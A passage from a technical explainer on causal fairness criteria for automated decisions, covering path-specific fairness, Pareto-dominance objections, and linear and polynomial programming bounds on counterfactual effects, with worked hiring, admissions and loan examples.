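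A correction would avoid the extra term by predicting from M − βA, which equals U_M. But this predictor puts a weight of −γβ on A to offset the influence of A on M. By Plečko and Bareinboim's definition, it has a direct effect and an equal and opposite indirect effect, so it fails their test on both routes. Yet each person would get the same prediction if their sex were different. In the hiring example, the correction adds two years to every woman's experience. An auditor who changed only the sex on an applicant's record would conclude that the program favours women.

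The correction requires each applicant's sex, which matters where the law restricts the use of protected attributes. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that the law can also make accuracy relevant. American law may let an employer use a factor correlated with a protected attribute if the business needs it and no less discriminatory practice would serve the employer equally well.

They tested their constraint method on 2018 American census data, predicting the salaries of government employees. Removing the indirect effect of gender, through family status, education and work, reduced accuracy the most. Removing the direct effect narrowed the gap between men's and women's predicted salaries the most for each unit of accuracy lost. They conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension when measured this way.

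### Are path-specifically fair policies worse for everyone?

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) make a more radical objection, which applies to the goal rather than to any one method. They imagine a college that can admit a limited share of its applicants. Its decision makers value both the number of students who will graduate and the diversity of the class, though they may weigh the two differently. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that a policy satisfying path-specific fairness is almost always "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that every one of these decision makers would prefer another policy within the same limit.

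"Almost always" here has the technical meaning that exceptions to the theorem are rare among all possible distributions, just as a point picked at random in a square will almost never lie on a particular line. The theorem also assumes that decision makers agree on how to rank applicants from the same group and on which applicants are worth admitting at all.

In a simulation of 100,000 applicants, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and test scores. The college sees only each applicant's race and test score. The unfair route runs from race through opportunities directly to the score, for example because some applicants can afford test preparation. The best policy that is fair along this route admits everyone with the same probability, regardless of their score.

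The proof of this second result starts with the applicants who have the highest chance of admission. If their race had been different along the unfair route, they might have had any of a range of scores, so their chance would have been an average over those scores. Fairness requires this average to equal the highest chance. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everyone in the other group must have the highest chance too. The same reasoning shows that all the remaining applicants must have it as well. If the college also knew applicants' ages, which race doesn't influence, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

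This doesn't necessarily apply to Chiappa's correction, because Nilforoshan and colleagues require that changing any applicant to any other group leave their expected decision the same, while the correction changes only the group that isn't the baseline. Suppose men are the baseline, and those with high scores have an 80% chance of admission and those with low scores 20%. Suppose also that 90% of high-scoring women and 30% of low-scoring women would have had high scores as men. The correction gives these women chances of 74% and 38%, which are what they could have expected as men.

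A man with a high score has an 80% chance. If half of women have high scores and the two sexes are otherwise alike, his chance would have averaged 65% had he been a woman. The policy is therefore fair to women by Chiappa's definition but fails the two-way test. It avoids the lottery and still rewards high scores in both groups. Whether this one-way protection is enough depends on whether men, the baseline group, have a claim to the same guarantee.

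The domination result also doesn't address people who object to unfair influence for its own sake, and who might accept fewer graduates in return for decisions that don't depend on who could afford test preparation. It has more force against people who adopt the criterion to help a disadvantaged group, because the alternative policy admits more of that group and produces more graduates. Plečko and Bareinboim similarly read the result as showing that a more useful policy with the same gap between groups almost always exists.

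Nilforoshan and colleagues describe one clear case in which the college does not need a lottery. If changing race would shift every applicant's score by the same amount, the college can use a different threshold for each group, separated by that amount, and be fair in both directions. Separate thresholds also work whenever everyone keeps their rank, because each applicant then has only one counterfactual score. So the assumption that makes the correction unique also removes the need for a lottery. They expect such cases to be rare, since race probably affects different people's scores in different ways. If so, many applicants would not keep their rank, and a correction that assumed they did would give them the wrong score.

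## Bounding the effect by linear programming: Wu and colleagues

If we can't justify an assumption that gives the unfair effect a single value, we can still calculate the lowest and highest values that fit the data and the causal graph. If both are close to zero, that is enough to conclude that the decision is fair, whichever causal model is true. Wu and colleagues find the two values by linear programming, a standard technique for maximizing or minimizing a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities.

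### Four rules for a party guest

The approach goes back to Balke and Pearl's *Counterfactual Probabilities* (2013), first published in 1994. In their example, Bob goes to 90% of the parties that Ann attends and stays away from 90% of those she misses. Neither is at tonight's party, and Balke and Pearl ask how likely it is that Bob would be there if Ann were.

The answer depends on why Bob sometimes breaks his habit. If he misses some of Ann's parties because he is ill or busy, the answer is 90%. If he breaks his habit only when he is angry with Ann, and then does the opposite of what she does, the answer is 100%, because he would have come tonight if he were angry.

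Bob's reasons could be endlessly complicated, but on any given night they lead him to follow one of only four rules:

| Rule | If Ann is absent | If Ann is present |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stays away | Stays away |
| 1 | Stays away | Comes |
| 2 | Comes | Stays away |
| 3 | Comes | Comes |

The variable that records which rule he is following is a response-function variable. Let q₀ to q₃ be the probabilities of the four rules, and assume that nothing else influences both guests. Bob's past behaviour gives two equations:

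q₂ + q₃ = 0.1

q₁ + q₃ = 0.9

Tonight's absences eliminate rules 2 and 3, leaving rules 0 and 1 with a total probability of 0.9. Bob would come only if he is following rule 1, so the probability that he would come is q₁/0.9. Since q₃ is between 0 and 0.1, q₁ is between 0.8 and 0.9, and the probability that he would come is between 89% and 100%. Any explanation of Bob's motives that is consistent with his past behaviour gives a probability in this range.

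Someone who knows Bob can add further constraints. If he is never spiteful, then q₂ = 0, so q₁ = 0.8 and the answer is exactly 89%.

Balke and Pearl also applied the method to an invented lawsuit with a hidden confounder. A company mails free samples of an antacid to a random 10% of households. Stomach pain may lead people to take the antacid and may also precede an ulcer, so comparing people who took it with people who didn't would be misleading. Using the random mailing, Balke and Pearl calculate that the antacid lowers the average risk of an ulcer by between 15 and 23 percentage points. The plaintiff, however, received a sample, took it and developed an ulcer. Among people with the same history, at most 7% would have developed an ulcer without taking the antacid. The antacid therefore almost certainly harmed the plaintiff, which bounds on the average effect alone would not reveal.

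### A first bound for the kite

Nabi and Shpitser had suggested bounding path-specific effects that the data don't determine, but considered finding such bounds an open problem in general. In 2018, Zhang, Wu and Wu's *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal* gave bounds for one such case, the kite. Their earlier procedure for altering a decision's probability table had dealt with kites by deleting arrows.

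The employer who may consider experience (M) but not last salary (L) provides an example. Let women be the baseline, so that here A is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man. M is 1 for long experience, L is 1 for a high last salary, and Y is 1 if the employer makes an offer. Suppose there are no hidden confounders, and that 30% of women and 60% of men have long experience. A high last salary is found among 20% of people with short experience and 80% of people with long experience. The chances of an offer (all these numbers are invented) are:

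| | Low last salary | High last salary |
|---|---|---|
| Short experience | 10% | 30% |
| Long experience | 20% | 90% |

The employer makes offers to 32.6% of women. The unfair effect is the change in this rate if every woman kept her own experience but had the last salary she would have had with a man's career. Calculating it requires each woman's experience under both sexes, which the data don't contain.

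Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by giving L whichever value is best or worst for the applicant. If every woman had a high last salary, the rate would be 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 48%. If every woman had a low one, it would be 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 13%. The effect therefore lies between −0.196 and 0.154. These bounds are correct but very conservative, because they allow everyone's salary to change, including the salaries of women who would have had the same experience as men.

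Kites also turned up in real data. In the Adult data, marital status influences income directly and also through education, which makes a kite if only education is unfair. Zhang and colleagues treated five attributes in turn as the unfair one and bounded the effect of sex on income through each, with a tolerance τ of 0.05:

| Attribute judged unfair | Lower bound | Upper bound | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
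| Education | −0.114 | 0.361 | Undecided |
| Occupation | −0.069 | 0.039 | Fair |
| Working hours | −0.027 | 0.072 | Undecided |
| Type of employer | −0.014 | 0.016 | Fair |
| Family relationship | −0.086 | 0.015 | Fair |

These verdicts are based only on the upper bounds. The algorithm checks for unfairness in the other direction by swapping the baseline, but the published figures are for only one baseline. If we also require the lower bound to be above −0.05, as Wu and colleagues later did, only the type of employer passes.

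Zhang and colleagues also used the bounds to improve how they altered the data. Removing the effect through education by deleting arrows meant cutting every route through it. Keeping the upper bound at 0.05 instead let some of education's influence remain and kept the altered data closer to the original, with a chi-squared distance of 11,060 rather than 14,990. They proved that the bounded method never does worse than deletion on the measure it minimises.

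### A bound for one person

Wu, Zhang and Wu next turned to counterfactual fairness, which includes effects along every causal path and conditions on an individual's record. In *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm* (2019), they assume that there are no hidden confounders. They prove that the counterfactual probability of a good decision can then be calculated from the data unless the facts about the person include a mediator, as a full record nearly always does.

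Their solution again replaces the unknown with its extremes. For someone with attribute a', mediators m and background c, the bounds are

min P(Y = 1 | a, m', c) ≤ P(Y(a) = 1 | a', m, c) ≤ max P(Y = 1 | a, m', c),

where the minimum and maximum run over all possible values m' of the mediators.

For the man in the earlier example who chose a less competitive department, this formula bounds his chance of admission as a woman between 10% and 50%, but in every model consistent with the data, that chance is between 16% and 33%. The formula's bounds are too wide because it doesn't use the shares of men and women who choose competitive departments.

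Wu, Zhang and Wu tested the bounds on artificial data with known equations. For four groups of people, the results were:

| Group | Lower bound | Upper bound | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.399 | 0.328 |
| 2 | 0.177 | 0.471 | 0.467 |
| 3 | −0.082 | 0.147 | −0.038 |
| 4 | 0.145 | 0.374 | 0.145 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the bounds correctly show unfairness to groups 1, 2 and 4. They are inconclusive for group 3, although the true effect on it is within the tolerance.

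The researchers used the same data to test the alternative of making an assumption and correcting for A. They trained a logistic regression on noise terms inferred with a version of Kusner and colleagues' method that assumes additive noise. For group 2, the effect of A on the predictions was 1.000, the largest possible value and no better than without any correction. The assumption was bound to be wrong here because the variables were categories linked by randomly chosen rules. The result therefore doesn't show how often additive noise fails in practice, but it does show that the correction can leave the effect at its maximum when the assumption is wrong.

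### PC fairness: choosing the facts and the paths

The first bound applies to a chosen set of paths but only for the whole population, while the second applies to an individual's record but only for all paths together. Neither allows for hidden confounders. Later in 2019, Wu and colleagues addressed these problems together with a single definition and method.

The definition starts with two choices, a set of facts o about the people concerned and a set of causal paths π. The path-specific counterfactual effect is

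PCE(π, o) = P(Y(a along π, a' elsewhere) = 1 | o) − P(Y(a') = 1 | o).

A predictor meets PC fairness, short for path-specific counterfactual fairness, if this effect is zero. It meets τ-PC fairness if the effect is at most τ in size. Many earlier criteria are special cases:

| Criterion | Facts | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| No total effect | None | All |
| No direct discrimination on average | None, or A | The arrow from A to Y |
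| No indirect discrimination on average | None, or A | Paths through attributes that the decision maker cannot justify using |
| No direct discrimination against a group | The direct causes of Y other than A | The arrow from A to Y |
| No direct discrimination against an individual | A and the rest of the record | The arrow from A to Y |
| Counterfactual fairness | A and the rest of the record | All |
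| Equal counterfactual error rates | A and the true outcome | Either the direct or the indirect paths |

In the last row, the true outcome is separate from the decision. For example, one could ask how race affects predictions of reoffending among defendants who did not go on to reoffend.

The definition also allows combinations that aren't in the table. One example from Wu and colleagues is indirect discrimination against an individual, which is measured by conditioning on the person's whole record and following the paths through unjustified attributes. They describe this case as unstudied, although Chiappa's correction was already meant to address it.

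The choice of facts to condition on matters as much as the choice of paths. At Berkeley, the direct effect averaged over women's applications was close to zero, but it was large for women who applied to department A. With the same paths and data, a college could therefore pass a test that conditions on no facts and fail one that conditions on department.

### From records to a linear programme

To calculate the bounds, Wu and colleagues give every variable a response-function variable, as Balke and Pearl did for Bob. If a variable has k possible values and its direct causes have n possible combinations of values, it has kⁿ possible rules. In the hiring example, M and L each have four rules. Y has two causes with four combinations of values, so it has 2⁴ = 16 rules. A has no causes, so its two "rules" are its two values.

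A type of person is a combination r of one rule for each variable, so this example has 2 × 4 × 4 × 16 = 512 types. The rules in a person's type determine both their actual record and what would have happened with a different value of A. The only unknowns are the shares P(r) of the population that belong to each type.

The data restrict these shares. The proportion of people with a particular record v must equal the total share of the types whose rules produce v:

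P(v) = Σ P(r), summed over the types r that produce v.

The effect is also a sum over types. To find the counterfactual outcome of one type in the kite, we follow its rules in order:

1. The rule for M gives two values, m₀ with A at 0 and m₁ with A at 1.
2. The rule for L gives the last salary l that follows from m₁, because the arrow from M to L is on the unfair path.
3. The rule for Y gives the decision that follows from l and m₀, because the arrow from M to Y is not on the unfair path.

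The first term of the effect is the total share of the types that receive an offer in step 3. The second term is the total share of the types that receive one when A is 0 throughout. To condition on facts o, we include only the types whose rules produce those facts and divide by P(o), which we get from the data.

Both the data and the effect are therefore weighted sums of the shares P(r), so the bounds are the solutions of two linear programmes:

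minimise and maximise PCE(π, o)

subject to Σ P(r) = P(v) for every record v, Σ P(r) = 1 over all types, and P(r) ≥ 0.

In the first condition, the sum again runs over the types that produce v. Each solution is a complete causal model that fits the data, so the method finds a model that attains each end of the interval. The method already allows for hidden confounders, because the shares let the rules depend on each other in any way. Assuming no hidden confounders means requiring the rules to be independent, which adds conditions that are not linear in general and can complicate the calculation.

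The bounds lead to one of three verdicts for a tolerance τ:

- **Fair**, if the whole interval lies between −τ and τ.
- **Unfair**, if the whole interval lies above τ or below −τ.
- **Undecided**, in every other case.

An undecided verdict means that the data fit both a model in which the effect is within the tolerance and a model in which it isn't. It doesn't mean that the decision is slightly unfair.

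### The kite, solved

We can now find the exact range for the hiring example. With no hidden confounders, Wu and colleagues point out that a kite needs response rules only for the variable that must take two values, which is M. The ordinary frequencies in the data are enough for L and Y. This reduces the 512 types to four:

| Rule | Experience as a woman | Experience as a man | Share | Chance of an offer, before and after | Change |
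|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Short | Short | q₀ | 14%, 14% | 0 |
| 1 | Short | Long | q₁ | 14%, 26% | +0.12 |
| 2 | Long | Short | q₂ | 76%, 34% | −0.42 |
| 3 | Long | Long | q₃ | 76%, 76% | 0 |

Under rule 1, a woman with short experience has a 20% chance of a high last salary, so her chance of an offer is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. With the longer career she would have had as a man, her chance of a high salary rises to 80%. The employer still sees her own short experience, so her chance of an offer becomes 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%.

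The other rows are calculated in the same way. Rule 2 has the larger change because this employer gives last salary much more weight when the applicant has long experience.

The programme is to minimise and maximise

0.12q₁ − 0.42q₂

subject to

q₂ + q₃ = 0.3

q₁ + q₃ = 0.6

q₀ + q₁ + q₂ + q₃ = 1,

with no share below zero. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives q₁ = q₂ + 0.3, so the effect equals 0.036 − 0.3q₂. Since q₂ can be anything from 0 to 0.3, the effect lies between −0.054 and 0.036.

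So we can't tell from the data whether using last salary hurts women or helps them. That depends on how many people would have had long experience only as women. If there are none, the salary route puts women at a 3.6 percentage point disadvantage. If they make up 12% of the population, the effect disappears, and if they make up more, using last salary helps women.

For careers, it may be reasonable to assume that nobody would have had less experience as a man, so A never lowers M. This is like the assumption that Bob is never spiteful. Under this assumption, q₂ is zero and the effect is exactly 0.036.

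We can sometimes reach a verdict without this assumption. With a tolerance of 0.1, the employer's use of last salary counts as fair even though the direction of the effect is unknown. With a tolerance of 0.05, the verdict is undecided because the lower bound is just outside the tolerated range, and under the assumption the use would count as fair.

One reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which published the paper, wanted more discussion of why the new bounds are tighter than the old ones. In this example, the new interval is 0.09 wide and the 2018 method's is 0.35. The older method lets any woman's last salary change in any direction. The linear programme changes the chance of a high salary only for people whose experience would differ, and it limits their number to values consistent with the 30% and the 60%.

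### What the tighter bounds decided

Wu and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data with four binary variables and no hidden confounder. They bounded the average effect along two unfair paths, where the earlier method is the one from 2018. They also bounded the effect along all paths for four groups with different records, where the earlier method is the one for counterfactual fairness. The verdicts use a tolerance of 0.1:

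| Effect | True value | Earlier bounds | New bounds | Earlier verdict | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.1793 | −0.2605 to 0.2656 | 0.1772 to 0.1836 | Undecided | Unfair |
| Group 1 | 0.3438 | 0.0878 to 0.5049 | 0.0878 to 0.5049 | Undecided | Undecided |
| Group 2 | −0.0557 | −0.4383 to −0.0212 | −0.0783 to −0.0212 | Undecided | Fair |
| Group 3 | 0.2318 | −0.1192 to 0.2979 | 0.1282 to 0.2847 | Undecided | Unfair |
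| Group 4 | 0.0800 | −0.2101 to 0.2070 | 0.0110 to 0.1499 | Undecided | Undecided |

The interval for the average effect narrowed the most, by a factor of about eighty. The results for groups were more mixed. The new method did not narrow the interval for group 1, which can happen when the data allow everyone in the group to have the most or the least favourable mediators. The true effect on this group was the largest of the four, but the verdict remained undecided because the lower bound was just below the tolerance.

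The results on the Adult data were similar. Wu and colleagues used seven attributes, reduced each to two values, and bounded the effect of sex on income for eight groups defined by age, education and marital status. Six of the eight intervals became narrower. In one group, the interval shrank from [0.0541, 0.2946] to [0.1498, 0.1944], which changed the verdict from undecided to unfair. In another, it shrank from [0.1676, 0.5289] to [0.4419, 0.5289], but the old bounds had already shown unfairness.

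Under the paper's rule, the new bounds classify four of the eight groups as unfairly treated, one as fairly treated and three as undecided. The earlier method would have given the same verdict for all but one group, so the main benefit for these data was a better idea of how large the effects were.

These verdicts are only as reliable as the data and the causal graph. The reviewer also noted that someone has to supply the graph and that every variable must be discrete. Reducing age or education to two values treats people as alike when they may not be. Wu and colleagues may also have counted the people in the test set twice. They report 65,123 records, which is the usual 48,842 plus 16,281, the size of the test set.

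### Intervals one unit wide

Wu and colleagues also generated data with a hidden confounder, and bounded the effect along two unfair paths for people with each of four records:

| Group | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4548 | 0.5452 | 1.0 | 0.1507 |
| 2 | −0.5565 | 0.4435 | 1.0 | −0.0928 |
| 3 | −0.5065 | 0.4935 | 1.0 | 0.0561 |
| 4 | −0.4598 | 0.5402 | 1.0 | 0.0548 |

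The effect is a group's counterfactual rate of good decisions minus its rate at the baseline. For people who already have the baseline attribute, the second rate is the one observed in the data. If that rate is 45.48% and the counterfactual rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, the effect could be anything from −0.4548 to 0.5452, which is the first row of the table. The other rows have the same form, so the method appears not to have narrowed the range of the counterfactual rates at all, which would explain the equal widths.

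The bow, in which a hidden confounder influences both A and Y, shows how this happens. Suppose we want to know how women would have fared as men. Their records show only how they fared as women. Without a hidden confounder, we could use the men's results, because women and men would follow each rule for Y in the same proportions. With a hidden confounder, those proportions may differ, and the records would be the same whether every woman would have succeeded as a man or every woman would have failed.

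An interval of this kind always includes zero, so it can never lead to a verdict of unfair. It can lead to a verdict of fair only if the tolerance is at least 0.5, which would allow almost any effect. Wu and colleagues say that the true effects fall within the bounds and that this validates the method. This confirms that the bounds are not wrong, but the test could not have failed, because these intervals contain every effect that the groups could possibly have had.

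Balke and Pearl's antacid case also had a hidden confounder, but their bounds were narrow enough to favour the plaintiff because the company had chosen households at random. This gave them a comparison that stomach pain couldn't distort. Records of hiring or lending rarely allow such a comparison, so bounds that allow for every possible hidden confounder will often be too wide to use.

### When the decision comes from a known formula

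So far, the rule for Y has been one of the unknowns. This makes sense for a manager, who may notice things about an applicant that nobody records. But a computer program uses only the inputs it receives, so its formula can replace the unknown rule.

If only the direct path is unfair and we know all the program's inputs, we can rerun the program with A changed, which shrinks the interval to a single number. This works even if hidden confounders link all the other variables.

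The formula is less conclusive when an unfair path runs through a mediator. In the hiring example, a woman with long experience and a high last salary has a 90% chance of an offer. If a manager makes the decision and hidden confounders may influence every variable, the effect of the salary route on women like her could be anything from −0.9 to 0.1, another interval one unit wide.

Now suppose a program makes offers with the probabilities in the table. If she had been a man, she might have had a shorter career and a low last salary. Given that low salary and her own long experience, the program would give her a 20% chance of an offer. Otherwise her chance would remain 90%. The effect lies between −0.7 and 0, so we know at least that the salary route doesn't harm her.

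The gain comes entirely from ruling out hidden influences on the decision. If we had already assumed there were none, and the facts did not include the decision itself, we would have got the same probabilities from the records as from the formula, and the interval for this woman would have been −0.7 to 0 either way. The formula would also leave the range for the average effect in the kite at −0.054 to 0.036, because the uncertainty is about people's careers.

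The experiments on counterfactual fairness show how much uncertainty can remain with a real predictor. Wu, Zhang and Wu trained a logistic regression and a support vector machine, another standard classifier, on the Adult data. They then bounded the effect of sex on the predictions for people with given values of age, education, marital status and type of employer. These are the results for four groups, before any repair to the predictors:

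| Group | Logistic regression | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 to 0.321 | −0.186 to 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.000 to 0.523 | −0.240 to 0.283 |
| 13 | 0.304 to 1.000 | 0.170 to 0.866 |
| 15 | 0.398 to 1.000 | 0.305 to 0.907 |

Both predictors are unfair to groups 13 and 15 at the paper's tolerance of 0.05, but the bounds don't settle whether groups 2 and 4 are treated fairly. The intervals are between 0.32 and 0.70 wide, even though the researchers trained the predictors themselves and assumed no hidden confounders. They used the older, looser formula, so linear programming might narrow some of these intervals. The remaining width would reflect uncertainty about the marriages, schooling and jobs the same people would have had if their sex had been different, which inspecting the predictor cannot resolve.

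## When the bounds are sharp, and how they are computed

Bounds are sharp if nobody can narrow them without further assumptions or data. Wu and colleagues call their bounds "guaranteed to be tight", meaning sharp, because the linear programme covers every causal model that fits the data. For some graphs, however, it also covers models that the graph excludes, because it lets a person's rules for different variables depend on one another even where the absence of a hidden confounder makes them independent. The interval still contains the true effect, but it can be much wider than necessary.

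### A model that breaks the graph

A small example from Bellot (2026), in *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, shows the problem. To give it a story, suppose an employer's decision (Y) depends on applicants' experience (M), which depends on whether they belong to an ethnic minority (A = 0) or to the majority (A = 1). The region where people grew up influences both A and M, but nobody recorded it. No hidden confounder affects Y. The applicants divide as follows:

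| | Short experience | Long experience |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 25% | 25% |
| Majority | 15% | 35% |

The employer makes offers to 40% of applicants with short experience and 60% of those with long experience.

We want the total effect of belonging to the majority on the chance of an offer. Majority applicants with long experience make up 35% of all applicants. If the minority half had belonged to the majority, anywhere from none to all of them might have had long experience. So if everyone belonged to the majority, between 35% and 85% would have long experience. By the same reasoning, the share would be between 25% and 75% if everyone belonged to the minority. The difference is between −40 and +60 percentage points. Long experience raises the chance of an offer by 20 percentage points, so the total effect is between −0.08 and 0.12.

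A linear programme that lets all the rules depend on one another gives bounds of −0.48 to 0.52. At the upper bound, every minority applicant would have received an offer as a member of the majority, and no majority applicant would have received one as a member of the minority. This would require the employer's rule for each applicant to depend on the applicant's group and career in a way that only a hidden confounder affecting Y could produce, and the graph has no such confounder.

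The narrower interval is justified only if that assumption holds. It would fail if the employer noticed some unrecorded skill that had also helped applicants gain experience. Bellot also calculates the share of applicants who would receive offers if everyone belonged to the majority. This share is between 47% and 57% in this graph, but between 27% and 77% if M and Y have a hidden confounder of their own. The wider interval is no narrower than if one hidden confounder influenced all three variables.

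### Canonical models and polynomial programmes

One can use the independence in the graph by giving each hidden cause its own probability distribution. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021) proved in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* that this is possible for any graph whose observed variables have finitely many values. One can replace each hidden cause, even one as complicated as a family's entire history, with a variable that has a limited number of states, without changing the graph or any counterfactual probability. They call the resulting models canonical.

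To find a sufficient number of states, one multiplies the numbers of rules for all the variables in the same district, the set of variables that hidden confounders link together. Suppose A influences M and M influences Y, all three are binary, and there are two hidden causes, U₁ of A and Y and U₂ of M and Y. A has two possible values, and M and Y have four rules each, so each hidden cause needs at most 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 states. The probability that someone would have experience m under attribute a, and would receive decision y with experience m', is

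P(M(a) = m, Y(m') = y) = Σ P(u₁) P(u₂),

summed over the pairs of states that produce both results. The equations that make the model fit the data have the same form.

Since P(u₁) and P(u₂) are both unknown, the problem now contains products of unknowns, which makes it a polynomial programme. Its solutions are sharp bounds. Balke and Pearl had solved this kind of problem only for special graphs, such as the one in the antacid case. But Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim acknowledge that solving a polynomial programme can take exponential time in the worst case.

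Products are harder because the average of two valid models may not be valid. Suppose everyone would have long experience and receive an offer in one model, and everyone would have short experience and receive no offer in another. Within each model, the rules for M and Y are independent because they don't vary. If we average the models, half the population has long experience and an offer, and half has neither. The rules are then perfectly correlated, so the average is not valid. In a linear programme, the average of two solutions is always a solution, and a solver can improve its answer step by step until it reaches the best one. With products, the same approach can stop at an answer that is better than those near it but not the best overall.

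Duarte and colleagues' program Autobounds (2024) deals with this by branch and bound. It divides the range of possible values into boxes and replaces the products in each box with linear limits. These limits give an outer interval that contains the sharp bounds, while the causal models the program finds along the way give an inner interval. The program divides the boxes further until the two intervals nearly agree. If the user stops it early, the outer interval is still valid, and the gap shows how much narrower it might become. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) uses the same framework and adds the result of each experiment as another equation.

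### When one linear programme is enough

Some problems that seem to need products can be rewritten as linear ones. In November 2026, Bellot gave a test that uses only the graph and the question to show when this is possible, provided that each district has at most two hidden causes.

The test starts by simplifying the problem. If a variable has no hidden confounder, and each term in the question needs its response to only one set of inputs, its ordinary frequencies can replace its rules. In the employer example, this applies to Y. Districts that don't affect the answer drop out. One linear programme then gives sharp bounds, whatever the frequencies in the data (as long as none is zero), if and only if three conditions hold:

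1. Each remaining district consists of a single variable without a hidden confounder, or has one hidden cause that influences all its variables, or has two hidden causes, one of which influences every variable with an observed cause.
2. The question doesn't multiply unknown probabilities from different districts, unless the data determine all but one of them.
3. Each district that dropped out could have produced any frequencies consistent with its place in the graph. Otherwise the programme might return an answer for data that the graph could never produce.

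The first condition allows some cases with two hidden causes because the variables that the larger one doesn't influence have no observed causes. Their "rules" are therefore simply their values, and the data give the frequencies of those values. The independence requirement then multiplies an unknown by a known number, which is still linear. The graph with 32 states passes the test because A has no observed cause and U₂ influences both M and Y.

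The employer example also meets the condition, since A and M share one hidden cause and Y keeps its ordinary frequencies. The hiring kite from the previous section, where the four shares q₀ to q₃ are the only unknowns, meets it as well, so its interval of −0.054 to 0.036 is sharp.

Bellot's example of a graph that fails is A → Y → D, with one hidden cause of A and Y and another of A and D. Suppose Y is a bank's decision to grant a loan and D is whether the applicant is still a customer a year later. Y and D both have observed causes, but neither hidden cause influences both Y and D, so the graph fails the first condition. The question is what share of applicants would get the loan if everyone had A = 1.

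Including D tightens the bounds in Bellot's example, even though D comes after the decision and cannot influence it. With the example's frequencies, leaving D out gives bounds of 1.7% and 61.8%, while a branch-and-bound search that includes D narrows them to about 2.1% and 58.2%. D helps because it carries information about the second hidden cause, which also influences A, and this limits how A and the bank's rule can be related. The simpler calculation without D is still valid here, and its interval is only about four percentage points wider.

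Questions about one person's record often fail the second condition. Suppose sex influences both an applicant's experience and their test score, there are no hidden confounders, and we want to know how the applicant would have fared with a different sex along every path. The answer depends on the product of two probabilities. One is the probability that someone with the applicant's experience would have had different experience if their sex were different, and the other is the equivalent probability for the test score. The data determine neither. A linear programme that lets the rules for experience and the rules for score depend on each other gives valid bounds, but they may not be sharp.

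Removing a hidden confounder can make a linear problem nonlinear and therefore harder. Suppose we ask how many applicants in the employer example would receive an offer as members of the majority but not as members of the minority. We need to know how the same applicant's Y would respond to each of two levels of experience, so the ordinary frequencies of Y are not enough. Because Y is in a separate district from A and M, the problem contains a product. If M and Y had a hidden confounder, all three variables would be in one district and the problem would be linear.

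Bellot's Python package applies the test and then chooses a solver. On six small problems that pass the test, its bounds agreed with those from Autobounds. For the employer example, the package took about a millisecond, while Autobounds reached its 25-second time limit. Bellot didn't compare them on graphs that fail the test, where a general solver such as Autobounds is most useful. Adding monotonicity keeps the problem linear because it only sets some shares to zero. Some limits on the strength of hidden confounding also keep it linear.

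Districts with three or more hidden causes are still an open problem. The test also requires discrete variables, as Wu and colleagues' method does.

### How quickly the programme grows

Even a linear programme can be too large to solve. A binary variable with three binary causes has eight possible combinations of inputs, so it has 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. With five binary causes, it has 2³², or more than four billion. Finer categories also increase the number of rules. A yes-or-no decision that depends on sex, five age groups and four levels of education has 40 combinations of inputs and about a trillion possible rules. The number of types of person is larger still, so researchers may have to reduce variables such as age or education to two values.

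One remedy is to merge types that cannot be distinguished using either the data or the question. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) does this for a cause and an outcome with n possible values each. The full programme has nⁿ × n unknowns, or 100 billion when n is 10. The reduced programme gives the same bounds with at most 2ᵏ × n² unknowns for a question that combines k counterfactual outcomes, or 400 when n is 10 and k is 2.

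Another way to save work would be to derive a general formula once and apply it to each new dataset, but such formulas quickly become unwieldy. *Fundamental Limits and Optimal Methods for Sharp Analytical Causal Bounds* (2026) shows that for graphs like the one in the antacid case, the number of expressions in any sharp formula grows exponentially with the number of values the outcome can take.

Leaving out variables also helps. Bellot proved that the bounds always stay valid after dropping variables that don't influence anything in the question, directly or indirectly. The bounds also stay sharp if no hidden cause links a dropped variable to one that remains. In the bank example, dropping D widened the interval because a hidden cause links D to A.

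Mediators are harder to drop, since a path-specific question usually depends on them. But they can be dropped for the total effect when a hidden confounder may influence every variable, because the bounds then depend only on the frequencies of A and Y.

In *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, Maringgele (2025) argues that researchers rarely use bounding methods because they have had little guidance on which to choose and few convenient tools. Maringgele compared bounding methods on thousands of simulated problems and released the methods in a single package.

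### Sampling models that fit the data

One can draw many models that fit the data and see how the effect varies among them, instead of searching for the most extreme models. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) does this with a Bayesian method that starts with a probability distribution over causal models (the prior) and updates it with the data.

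Their method needs fewer hidden states than counting rules would suggest. For a district of four binary variables, they prove that 2⁴ + 1 = 17 states per hidden cause are enough to represent the data and one fairness measure. Counting rules could give thousands. The sampler then works as follows:

1. It gives each person's record a random hidden state and chooses rules that reproduce the records.
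2. It redraws each person's state, favouring those that are probable given the record and the current model.
3. It chooses new rules that fit the records and states, and draws new probabilities for the states, based on the prior and on how many people are in each.
4. It calculates the fairness measure in the resulting model and returns to step 2.

In the audit described below, Rho and colleagues discarded the first 2,000 rounds, kept the next 4,000, and used the middle 95% of the results as their interval.

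They first tested the sampler on 50,000 simulated records with four binary variables. The true model had no hidden confounders, but the data couldn't rule them out, so the graph allowed for two. The 95% intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects. The spurious effect is the part of the gap between groups that comes from common causes of A and Y rather than from A's influence on Y. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the intervals covered all the values that the data allowed.

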